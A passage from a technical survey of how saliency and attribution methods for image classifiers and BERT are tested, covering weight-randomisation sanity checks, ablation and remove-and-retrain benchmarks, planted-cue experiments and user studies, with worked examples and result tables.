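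Both verdicts are correct, but they apply to different uses. The signed scores that a program reads depend on the network's weights, but a person looking at a map of absolute values sees a bird whether or not the model has been scrambled. Many tools display absolute values, so the failure matters in practice, though it comes as much from how the map is drawn as from the formula behind it. Keeping the signs helps less with guided backpropagation, whose signed map for the network trained on shuffled labels still gave most of the digit a positive score.

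### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues attack the test from the other side and ask what a pass is worth. The SSIM formula contains the covariance k between the two maps within a window. Suppose k is never negative. Then for given means and variances, the score is closest to zero when k = 0, where it is at most

C₂ / (v + v′ + C₂)

where v and v′ are the variances of the two maps. For maps scaled to between −1 and 1, the constant C₂ is usually 0.0036, so with variances of 0.1 the score is below 0.02. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of zero on average, so no informative method can beat them. The same holds for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between suitably scaled maps.

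Adding random noise that changes whenever the weights change can make an edge detector appear to depend strongly on the model, even though the detector ignores the model and everything recognisable in its maps comes from the image. If the noise has nine times the variance of the edges, two maps of the same image made with different weights have a correlation of only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

To calibrate their similarity measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise, and noise maps with each other. All the similarities were close to zero. They used these results to show that a high similarity is meaningful, but the results also show that a low similarity may not be.

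This is a particular problem for the plain gradient. In ReLU networks, gradients statistically resemble noise, and Nie and colleagues proved that the gradient map of a wide random network approaches pure noise. The last steps of the cascade therefore compare the trained network's gradient map with something close to noise, so the similarity will be near zero whatever the trained map contains. Binder and colleagues measured a mean squared difference close to 2 for both the gradient and integrated gradients, about what two unrelated maps would give.

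The objection does nothing for the methods that failed, since noise cannot explain why two maps are alike.

### What scrambling leaves in place

Binder and colleagues also argue that even a perfectly faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of smooth water, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the patch dark both before and after the randomization.

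To illustrate this with VGG-16, they kept the trained weights up to layer 12, randomised the rest five times, and made LRP maps. In all of them, the outline of a fish and the ball and flagstick in a golf scene remained visible, while a lake's surface, skin and grass were still marked as unimportant. A very similar pattern appeared when they explained the total activation at layer 12 without using the upper layers.

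Their Theorem 2 concerns the parts of the image that do get a response. Take a unit whose incoming weights are random with mean zero, and divide its inputs into a large-valued and a small-valued group, where every value in the first is at least K times every value in the second. If the large group adds a positive amount to the unit, the probability that the small group adds even more is at most

½ − (1/π) · arctan(K / γ),  with γ = √(number of small inputs / number of large inputs)

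For 10 large inputs and 90 small ones, γ is 3. The bound is then about 9% if the large values are ten times the small ones, and 25% if they are three times as large. So regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will probably also dominate the output of the random layers above. The theorem covers a single unit. For whole networks, the evidence comes from experiments and from activation statistics in three trained classifiers, where the estimated probabilities were fairly low.

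This explains why a map's bright areas may stay where they are, but not why their signs would stay the same. Suppose two regions have activations of 10 and 1. With trained weights of 1 and 1, they contribute 10 and 1. With random weights of −0.6 and 0.8, they contribute −6 and 0.8. The first region still has the larger effect, but it now lowers the output. A faithful signed map would show this reversal. The theorem therefore justifies integrated gradients keeping the same picture when the signs are dropped, but not a method whose map hides the reversal. Binder and colleagues themselves say that the test should use signed scores.

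They also tested ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When they randomised one convolutional layer near the top, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with their original values. The network was still computing nearly the same thing, so a faithful map should hardly change, and the LRP map hardly did. When they used LRP to separate the two routes, the part of the map that came through the skip connection stayed the same, while the weaker part that came through the random layer changed.

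This is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from tests that scramble a single layer of such a network. It is a weaker objection to the cascade, which starts with the layer that computes the logits, because the signal cannot bypass that layer.

### Finding the right pixels without knowing the class

In an ablation test, Binder and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the methods that look worst under randomisation were the best at finding the patches of an image that affected a network's confidence. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they took the 30 patches that a map scored highest, replaced them one after another with patches from a blurred copy of the image, and measured how fast the confidence of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

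For example, suppose the layers that all classes share respond to the parts of a photograph with 8 for a bird, 2 for a branch and 0 for the sky. The logit for "bird" is the bird response plus the branch response, or 8 + 2 = 10. The logit for "boat" is the branch response minus the bird response, or 2 − 8 = −6.

| Part covered | "Bird" logit | "Boat" logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −6 |
| Bird | 2 | 2 |
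| Branch | 8 | −8 |
| Sky | 10 | −6 |

A map of the shared responses, (8, 2, 0), ranks the parts correctly by importance for both classes, so it would do very well in the ablation test. But the map is the same for "bird" and "boat", so it does not show that the bird counts for one class and against the other. Randomising the weights of the two logits would not change the map.

SplitLRP, introduced in *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026), behaves almost exactly like this. The paper rewrites a trained ReLU network as the difference of two networks with no negative weights, without changing its predictions. The rewriting uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. For example, when a = 5 and b = 2, both sides equal 3. SplitLRP then applies LRP's ε-rule to the rewritten network.

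Replacing the weights of VGG-16's last three layers, the fully connected ones, with random numbers barely changed the SplitLRP maps. For the version that stops at layer 7, the rank correlation with the original maps was 1.000 and the HOG similarity was 0.997. These maps therefore contain almost no information about how the network chose a class.

But the same maps did well when Zimmermann and Loho removed pixels in order of their scores and measured the drop in the class's logit. Over the first 20% of pixels, SplitLRP scored 2.290 (higher is better), guided backpropagation taken at an early layer scored 2.302, integrated gradients scored 1.851, and a random order scored 1.585. This agrees with the earlier ablation results, but the comparison somewhat favours SplitLRP and guided backpropagation, because the team chose the best layers for those two methods on a separate set of images and did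 not do so for integrated gradients.

The random order also did surprisingly well, beating Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that scored 1.245, and even the exact outline of the object, filled in by hand, which scored 1.054. Removing scattered pixels probably damages an image more than blotting out one region. Fine-grained maps therefore have some advantage in tests that remove single pixels, whatever the maps are based on. Binder and colleagues used larger blurred patches, which should reduce this effect. But they compared attribution methods only with one another, not with an edge detector, so their results don't show how well a map made without the network would have done.

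LRP has also outperformed the gradient on a newer type of network. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tested attribution methods on ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of square patches. In its pixel-removal test, where lower scores are better, two versions of LRP scored 6.43 and 6.64, and the plain gradient scored 8.08.

Ablation and randomisation tests therefore measure different things and do not contradict each other. An ablation test that uses only the map's ranking of the pixels measures whether the map finds the parts of the image that the network responds to. Scrambling the upper layers measures whether the map depends on how the network uses those parts to choose a class. One could connect the two by ablating pixels in the order given by the map for a randomly chosen wrong class. If the right class's score fell as fast as it does with the right class's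 own map, that map's success in the ablation test would not depend on the class it was supposed to explain.

### Attempts to repair the test

Binder and colleagues suggest several changes to the test, such as counting only the pixels that the lower layers respond to, since the others should stay dark anyway, or leaving out the part of the explanation that comes through a skip connection. They concede that these changes are hard to define in general or have to be worked out anew for each architecture, which would remove the test's main attraction. They also think scrambling from the bottom up may be more meaningful, because it removes the strongly activated features that their Theorem 2 depends on.

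A simpler fix is to change how the maps are scaled. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute score. A single extreme pixel can then darken all the others, so two maps may differ only because one has an outlier. Binder and colleagues divided by the square root of the average squared score, which depends on every pixel. Either kind of scaling changes SSIM but not rank correlation.

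How much this choice matters is clear from the results of Zimmermann and Loho after they scrambled the last three layers of VGG-16. Lower values mean that a map changed more:

| Method | HOG similarity | Spearman correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, layer 26 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.446 |
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
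| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |

SplitLRP and DeconvNet are almost completely insensitive to the scrambled layers when measured by rank correlation, but appear more sensitive than integrated gradients when measured by SSIM. A difference in overall strength could cause this reversal. If every score in a map shrinks to 40% of its value, the ranking stays the same, but SSIM falls to about 0.48 when its constants are negligible. A change in strength doesn't indicate which pixels matter, so rank correlation is the better guide for these two methods. The gradient's Spearman correlation of 0.416 is higher than one might expect, probably because the software returns absolute values for this method by default.

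Zimmermann and Loho blame SplitLRP's insensitivity on exploding gradients, which the non-negative weights cause. The convergence theorem of Sixt and colleagues suggests a more direct explanation. When all the weights and activations are non-negative, the ε-rule passes back only positive shares, just as the z⁺-rule does, so its maps should converge in the same way. The results fit this explanation, since the version that stopped at layer 26 passed through the fewest layers and changed the most, though still only slightly.

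They also say that their other two methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, depend more strongly on the learned weights than every baseline, but their table supports this only for SSIM. The two methods' rank correlations ranged from 0.096 to 0.729, while gradient times input reached 0.082. Both methods' HOG similarities were all higher than those of DeepLIFT and the gradient methods.

The noise problem calls for a different control, in which the weights change but the network's behaviour hardly does. Such a change should alter a noisy map but not a faithful one. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind, made to check that compressing small medical classifiers did not alter their explanations. Converting the networks to 8-bit arithmetic left 99.98% of predictions unchanged. Across 3,600 pairs of maps, the average rank correlation was 0.994, and the highest-scoring tenth of the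 patches overlapped by 97% on average. These maps come from scores built into the network and not from a separate attribution method, but the same control would work for gradients or LRP. Requiring a method's maps to stay stable under this control and to change after randomisation would be a much harder test than randomisation alone.

### Comparing paths instead of maps

*Playing the Network Backward* treats the backward pass as a game between two players, who stand for evidence for and against the output. Their moves trace paths from the output back to the pixels, and each path has a probability. Under suitable rules, adding up the weighted paths gives exactly the gradient or the result of LRP's αβ-rules. The usual attribution map records only where the paths end, so two networks could have the same map even if their paths took entirely different routes.

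The framework therefore compares the probabilities of whole paths, using the Hellinger distance

H = √(1 − Σ √(P(path) · Q(path)))

where P and Q are the probabilities in the two networks. H is 0 if they agree on every path and 1 if they have no path in common. Suppose one network sends every path through hidden unit 1 and another sends every path through hidden unit 2, and in both cases half of the paths end at each of two pixels. The maps are identical, but H is 1.

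When the researchers scrambled networks from the top down, H rose at the first random layer and then levelled off near its value for a fully random network. But some maps still partly resembled the originals. The researchers report rank correlation and HOG similarity for the maps, but not SSIM. On ViT-B/16 with fully random weights, the standard αβ-rule's map had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of any method tested. On VGG-16, the figure for the LRP ε-rule was 0.341. The researchers accept that the maps fail the test, and argue that the information is lost between the paths and the map.

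That may be right, but H can be high even when the changes do not matter. In the example with two hidden units, the second network could be the first with its units and their connections swapped. It would compute the same function, but H would still be 1. H also does not depend on how much weight each path carries. On VGG-16, the version of the game that corresponds to LRP gave an H of 1.000 even between two photographs of the same class in the same trained network. If H is already at its maximum for such ordinary differences, we can learn little from a value near 1 after randomisation. A change in the paths also does not help someone who sees only the map.

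### What a pass and a fail license

Failing the test shows that a map carries little information about whatever the experimenter scrambled. If only the upper layers were randomized, the map cannot explain how those layers distinguish between classes, and it is unsuitable for finding faults in them. Before concluding this, the experimenter must rule out other causes of failure: dropped signs, blank areas, images that contain nothing but the object, and scrambled layers that the network can bypass. The case against guided backpropagation survives these checks because it also rests on evidence from intact networks, where the method's maps for different classes are nearly the same.

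A map that fails these tests can still be useful. Guided backpropagation can show which parts of an image get through the early layers, and the ablation results suggest that those parts often affect the output. Adebayo and colleagues recommend rejecting a method only for tasks that need the information it lacks.

A pass shows only that the scores depend in some way on the scrambled part. Noise passes, and so would Eigen-CAM, whose map changes with the network's weights but is the same for every class. Binder and colleagues accept that scrambling the weights should alter an explanation, but they recommend treating the result as pass or fail. If two methods both pass, lower similarity between the maps before and after scrambling doesn't make one method better, since it may just be noisier. Testing whether a map that passes is also correct requires a network whose basis for its predictions is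 already known.

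## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows exactly which parts of an image an ordinary network uses, so researchers build test cases where the answer is known. Some cut connections inside a network so that part of the image cannot affect its output. Others make images in which only one part carries information about the class, or add a cue such as a hospital tag and check that the network relies on it. If something conspicuous lies outside the part that matters, a method that marks whatever stands out will mark it and fail the test.

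### A network with a wall inside it

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau used the strictest design in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024). They used ImageNet to train a version of VGG-16 whose last convolutional layer has 256 feature maps of 14 × 14 positions. In the next layer, they held all the weights from the bottom nine rows at zero throughout training. Each position in the other five rows responds to a large area of the image, so the part that cannot affect the output is only a band 54 pixels high, or 24% of the image. The network's top-1 accuracy on the validation images was 66.5%, compared with 71.5% when those weights were not held at zero.

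Grad-CAM highlighted parts of the band anyway, because it gives each feature map a single weight, the gradient averaged over all positions. Suppose a feature map has two positions, one above the wall with activation 4 and gradient 1, and one behind it with activation 6 and gradient 0. The weight is then 0.5, so the heatmap shows 2 above the wall and 3 behind it, even though the position behind the wall cannot affect the output.

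The pattern behind the wall comes from the activations, which follow the content of the image. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a version of this for a random network that has one convolutional layer and more than 20 filters and cannot use the lower half of its feature maps. The expected Grad-CAM score at any position is at least a constant times the length of the image patch there, so it is positive wherever the patch is not black. This result is weaker than it seems, because the weighted sum of the feature maps in a random network is negative as often as it is positive, and the average is above zero only because Grad-CAM's final ReLU turns negative values into zeros. The experiment with the trained network is therefore the more important evidence.

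For that experiment they made two sets of 100 images. Each image shows two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one mostly in the unseen band. They made one set by joining strips of ImageNet photographs and the other with an image generator. They then measured

μ = ‖map within the unseen band‖ / ‖whole map‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. This is not a share of the total. A map with the same score everywhere would have a μ of √(54/224), or 0.49.

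| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |

Grad-CAM did much better than an even map, but its μ was 0.227 and the right answer is zero. This means about 5% of the sum of its squared scores lies in the unseen band, even though Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than an even map.

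HiResCAM multiplies the gradient by the activation at each position before adding up the feature maps. In the example above it correctly gives 4 and 0. But it errs in the opposite direction by leaving the bottom 61% of the image blank, although the network takes input from all but 24% of the image. This happens because each position in the last convolutional layer corresponds to one spot on the heatmap but responds to a much larger area of the image.

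This experiment doesn't show how often Grad-CAM makes this mistake in ordinary networks. Many classifiers, including ResNets, average each feature map over all positions before a single final layer. The gradient is then the same at every position of the last feature maps, so using one weight per map loses no information. The mistake can occur only in a network that treats positions differently, as VGG-16 can, and the wall makes that difference as large as possible.

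### Images with an uninformative half

Shah and colleagues used images of a digit and an uninformative patch, so only the digit could help a network classify them. Leakage made the gradients of ordinary networks mark both. It also affected integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, ablation with small squares, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. When the digit was always at the top, all of these methods marked only the digit. Those networks had learned to ignore the lower half, since their accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, barely above chance, on images with the digit at the bottom.

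This result favours guided backpropagation, because a method that only redraws the image would have marked the patch in the fixed-position images too. The guided backpropagation maps for these small networks must have depended on what the network had learned about location. This is compatible with the results on VGG-16, where the maps depended on the early layers but hardly on the class.

The ablation result raises a doubt about the supposed right answer, because ablation measures an actual effect on the output. Blanking out the patch had changed almost none of the predicted labels, but a logit can change without changing the label. The patch may have had a small real effect that could look large in a map rescaled for display. Shah and colleagues did rule out the explanation that the marks were left over from the random starting weights. The gradients after training were at least ten times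 as large as those before training, and the two were uncorrelated.

### Removing pixels and retraining

ROAR ("remove and retrain") is an attempt to test attributions on photographs, where the right attribution is not known. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) rank the pixels of every training and test image by their attribution scores, replace the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the highest-ranked pixels were the informative ones, the new network should be inaccurate.

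Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images reduced the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unlike the original network's training data, not from missing information.

The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet after removal of the top 90% of pixels and retraining, averaged over five networks. Lower is better.

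| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41% |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 11.09% |
| Random | 63.53% |
| Sobel edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |

On all three of Hooker and colleagues' datasets, three widely used methods did worse than both a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network. The exception was guided backpropagation, which did slightly better than random on every dataset when they removed only 10% of the pixels, though they write that the result held at every level of removal.

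Some of the failure comes from ranking by signed scores, which puts the strongest evidence against a class last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, guided backpropagation improved by 8.43 percentage points at 90% removal, and all three methods became slightly better than random. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-squared also compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image. VarGrad then takes the variance of the results, and SmoothGrad-squared takes the average of their squares.

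Much of those two methods' success may come from their tendency to remove whole objects, whereas the others remove scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested two random rankings on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Accuracy was 61.95% after removing 90% of the pixels at random, but only 5.33% after removing a randomly placed rectangle of the same size. Neither ranking contains any information about a network, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the removed area.

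Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real methods before ranking the pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to correct other biases. Across methods, the coarseness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found the same effect two years earlier. When pixels were removed according to rankings from integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. The researchers suspected that its smooth maps were the reason, and when they smoothed the maps of their own method, it matched Grad-CAM.

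A more basic difficulty, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the network that the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird by its beak alone, although the wings would identify it equally well. A perfect map marks the beak. When the beak is removed, the new network learns to use the wings, so its accuracy stays high and the perfect map gets a bad score. The painted-over region can also reveal the class, since removing the strokes of a 3 may leave a gap in the shape of a 3. ROAR scores therefore depend on how the information is spread over the images as well as on how good the attribution is. This may be why guided backpropagation did badly on ROAR but well in the occlusion test of Binder and colleagues, which used larger patches and did not retrain the network.

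### Planted cues

Planting a cue in the training data creates a realistic version of the problem engineers want attribution maps to solve. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and normal if, for each cue, fewer than 10% did.

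They then made maps of images with the tag and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using SSIM:

| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, faulty | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, faulty | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

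The maps marked the tag even in networks that did not rely on it. Without this comparison, the results for the faulty networks would suggest that all four methods work and that guided backpropagation works best. For dog breeds, the gradient's map was even closer to the ideal map for the normal network than for the faulty one. Guided backpropagation has the highest score in every row, perhaps partly because its maps and the ideal map are both mostly blank, which raises SSIM.

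No method reliably revealed the blurred background. This is what one would expect of maps that follow edges, since blurring removes edges.

The methods also helped little on images without the tag, which may be the only images that an engineer who doesn't know about the tag thinks to inspect. For bone age, the guided backpropagation maps of faulty and normal networks had a similarity of 0.75. The other methods' maps differed more, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, but nothing in them pointed to a tag, since a map of pixels can hardly mark an object that is not in the image.

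Grad-CAM can mark the place where an absent object would have been. In an experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to associate a white square in the corner with the label "automobile". On images without the square, the Grad-CAM map still peaked at that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the gradient. The textbook concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector. That may be true if the network's output depends on whether the corner is empty. But Grad-CAM can also mark places that have no effect on the output, so a test of this explanation would be to alter the corner and measure how the output changes.

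### Conspicuous or informative

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attribution maps follow what a network has learned or what stands out in the image. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They then put the watermark on test images and measured how much importance each map assigned to the watermarked area, compared with the average for the whole image.

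The networks trained with the uneven watermark relied on it. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on images like those in training but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The maps barely reflected this reliance. For all five methods, including integrated gradients, DeconvNet and two versions of LRP, whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector. They also gave the watermark less importance when the images were encoded so that bright areas had small values.

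These results undermine the common argument that a classifier relies on whatever LRP highlights. An earlier study found that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and took this as proof that the classifier relied on it. The results of Clark and colleagues suggest that LRP might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had ignored it. The classifier may still have relied on the watermark, but showing this requires comparing it with a network trained without the watermark, or testing it on pictures with the watermark removed.

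The maps may still have been faithful, because a network can use a feature that carries no information about the class. Suppose one input is the sum of a signal of 1 and glare of 3, and a second input measures only the glare. The best model subtracts the second input from the first. Gradient times input gives the two inputs scores of 4 and −3. The −3 is correct, because the output would rise from 1 to 4 if the second input were zero. Clark and colleagues point out that a good classifier may likewise need to use an uninformative watermark, to remove it from the animal underneath.

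Even the networks trained without the watermark seem to have responded to it. Their AUROC was 0.90 on clean images, 0.87 when half of each class had the watermark and 0.85 when it was mostly on dogs. So the maps were probably right to assign some importance to that area. They fail to show whether a network has learned a shortcut, but it remains unclear how far they misrepresent its computation, because the answer key records what is informative, not what the network used.

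Several recent benchmarks have the same weakness. They penalize attribution to the background, even though a trained network may respond to the background or use it to cancel noise. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and counts any attribution to the background as an error. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses block shapes in noise and artificial lesions in brain scans, and scores maps by whether they mark only the shape or lesion.

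Many different models can fit the same data equally well, so data alone cannot determine the right attribution. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by building the models by hand, but a handmade model may have little in common with a trained one. A compromise is to keep the trained network and intervene on the image. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes a dataset of artificial birds assembled from beaks, wings and other parts, which lets researchers compare attributions with the effect of changing a part.

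*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) intervenes on classifiers that take both an image and a text, searching for edits that change the prediction. The researchers planted a hospital marker in medical images and measured the overlap between the area a method highlighted and the marker's true area, as a fraction of the area covered by either. The overlap was 0.84 for their method and 0.15 for the best method that scores the input directly. With a marker on handwritten digits, the figures were 0.97 and 0.56. They tested only cases in which they had verified that the network followed the marker, with at most 15 candidate images per group. The comparison also favours a search for decisive edits, because a single planted marker is what such a search should find.

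### Whether people notice a faulty network

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people reject a faulty network. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". The researchers told one group about possible planted cues and told the other nothing. Participants got SmoothGrad maps, scores for how strongly the network relied on named concepts (a method called TCAV), the most influential training images, or only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

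| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Faulty network, not warned | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and the TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty network. TCAV has an advantage because it tests only concepts that someone has already named. The SmoothGrad maps gave some help, since even people without a warning rated the faulty network one point lower than the normal one. But a median of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would want a clearer judgment before using a classifier.

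An earlier study by the same group, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), had a similar result with networks that relied on the background of the image. People who saw gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients maps gave the faulty network widely varying ratings. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task. A good score would show that the explanations of faulty and normal networks differ enough to tell the networks apart, but a person looking at them may still miss the difference.

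## Language models under randomisation, and the surface features of words

Software usually displays attribution scores for a text as coloured highlights on the words. Because the words are always visible, readers cannot tell by eye whether the scores have copied the input, as they can when the attribution map for an image redraws the cat in it. One score per token is too little to reproduce a word, but the score may follow some property of the token that anyone could look up without running the model. The main candidates are the length of the token's embedding vector, the word's rarity, its position in the text, and whether it is a punctuation mark or the first token.

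An attribution score that follows word rarity would mark "dull" in "the plot is dull." and look like a good explanation of a negative verdict. Most readers would suspect a problem if the score favoured punctuation and marked the full stop instead. But a model may really rely on punctuation or position, just as an image classifier may rely on edges. For text, input reconstruction therefore means that surface features predict the scores, and that the scores hardly change when the model's weights or the explained output change.

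### Why the proofs for images do not carry over

The theorem of Nie and colleagues concerns guided backpropagation in a network with many small filters. Transformers, which most current language models use, have no filters of that size. A transformer multiplies each token's whole embedding by large matrices and passes information between tokens by attention, a form of weighted averaging. In the base version of BERT, an embedding has 768 entries and each block has a hidden layer of 3,072 units. By the rough formula given earlier, guided backpropagation through one random ReLU layer of that shape would return a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.54 to the embedding, compared with 0.89 for the small image patches.

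The choice of method matters more. The usual methods for text are the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. These keep negative signals, so neither proof covers them. The remaining possible cause of reconstruction is the multiplication by the input, which makes the picture appear in the map when the input is an image.

### Scrambling an image classifier and BERT

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of this multiplication on both image and text inputs. They computed integrated gradients with and without the final factor x − x′, which they call the input multiplier. Then they randomised each network's weights from the top layer down, with ten random draws at every step.

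On the image classifier Inception, the maps with the multiplier still showed the picture after scrambling. The maps without the multiplier looked random from the third scrambled layer on, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original map was roughly half as high. Similarly, in a network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, only the maps with the multiplier kept the shape of the digit.

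The text experiments used BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each token's score was the sum of the scores for all the entries in its embedding. Randomisation started at the classification layer and moved down through the rest of the network. The median cosine similarity to the original scores fell to about zero as soon as the top layer was random, both with and without the multiplier. Training on shuffled labels also changed the highlighted words.

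Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attributions are more sensitive to a model's weights for text than for images. They give two reasons. The entries of an embedding don't form a visible pattern as the pixels of a photograph do, and the positive and negative products of embedding and gradient entries cancel when summed. For example, an embedding of (1, −2, 1) and a gradient of (3, 1, −1) give the products 3, −2 and −1, which sum to zero.

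Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure, which was SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The two cases look alike when measured by Spearman correlation. On Inception, that correlation dropped to about zero after the first scrambled layer, again with and without the multiplier, although a person could still see the picture in one of the two sets of maps. So a signed correlation near zero for text does not rule out that the scores still reflect something of the input. The results also come from few inputs. The main figures show a single example, which was checked against averages over ten.

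They also tracked infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict the change in the output when the input changes slightly. On Inception, average infidelity rose from 2.8 to 12.7 million partway through the scrambling. On BERT, it stayed close to zero throughout, which they took as a sign that the explanations remained trustworthy. That interpretation is compatible with the low cosine similarity, because the new scores can describe the scrambled BERT correctly and still look nothing like the trained model's scores.

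### What a sum over the embedding can hide

Cancellation explains why the signed scores change, but it doesn't remove the embedding's length from them. Suppose that scrambling turns the gradient for a token into a list of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The sum of the products eᵢgᵢ is then also Gaussian with mean zero, and its standard deviation is the length of the embedding, ‖e‖. Its sign is random, but its expected size is

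E|Σᵢ eᵢgᵢ| = √(2/π) · ‖e‖ ≈ 0.80 ‖e‖

Tokens with embeddings of length 2 and 1 therefore get scores with average sizes of 1.60 and 0.80. For four tokens with embeddings of length 2, 1, 2 and 1, one network might give the scores (1.6, 0.8, 1.6, 0.8) and another (1.6, −0.8, −1.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity of these two lists is zero, but a display that shows only the size of each score would highlight the tokens identically.

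The sum is a noisy guide to length, since the token with the longer embedding gets the larger absolute score in only 70% of random networks even when it is twice as long. Other ways of reducing the products to one number follow length far more closely. The L1 norm adds up their absolute values, and the L2 norm is the length of the list of products, so nothing cancels in either. The table compares two tokens whose embeddings differ in length by 10%, for embeddings with 768 entries of equal size:

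| Score for a token | Typical size with a random gradient | How often the longer embedding scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the products, sign dropped | 0.80 times the length | 53% |
| L2 norm of the products | About the length itself | Over 99% |
| L1 norm of the products | 0.80 times the sum of the absolute entries | Over 99% |
| L2 norm of the gradient alone | The same for every token | 50% |

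If a few large entries dominate the embeddings, the norms follow length less reliably. Still, someone who switches from a sum to a norm because the sum looks erratic may be replacing noise with scores that reflect a property of the vocabulary.

All of this is inferred from algebra, not measured, and the design of transformers weakens the inference. Most transformers contain normalisation steps, which rescale a token's vector to a standard size. BERT does this at the start. Doubling the vector before that step changes nothing that follows, so its gradient is halved and the product of gradient and input stays the same. Embeddings of length 1 and 2 would therefore get scores of the same average size. In many newer models, the original vector also bypasses the first normalisation step, so the smaller gradient only partly offsets the larger vector. The scores also depend on which vector the software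 treats as the input. If it uses the vector after normalisation, all tokens have vectors of similar length, so length can do little to make their scores differ.

### How many top words survive

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) made the closest measurement in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, using the L2 norm. They trained four BERT-family models on each of four tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial news and predicting a person's profession from a short biography. For each text, they compared the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens from one model with the top quarter from a second model. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either.

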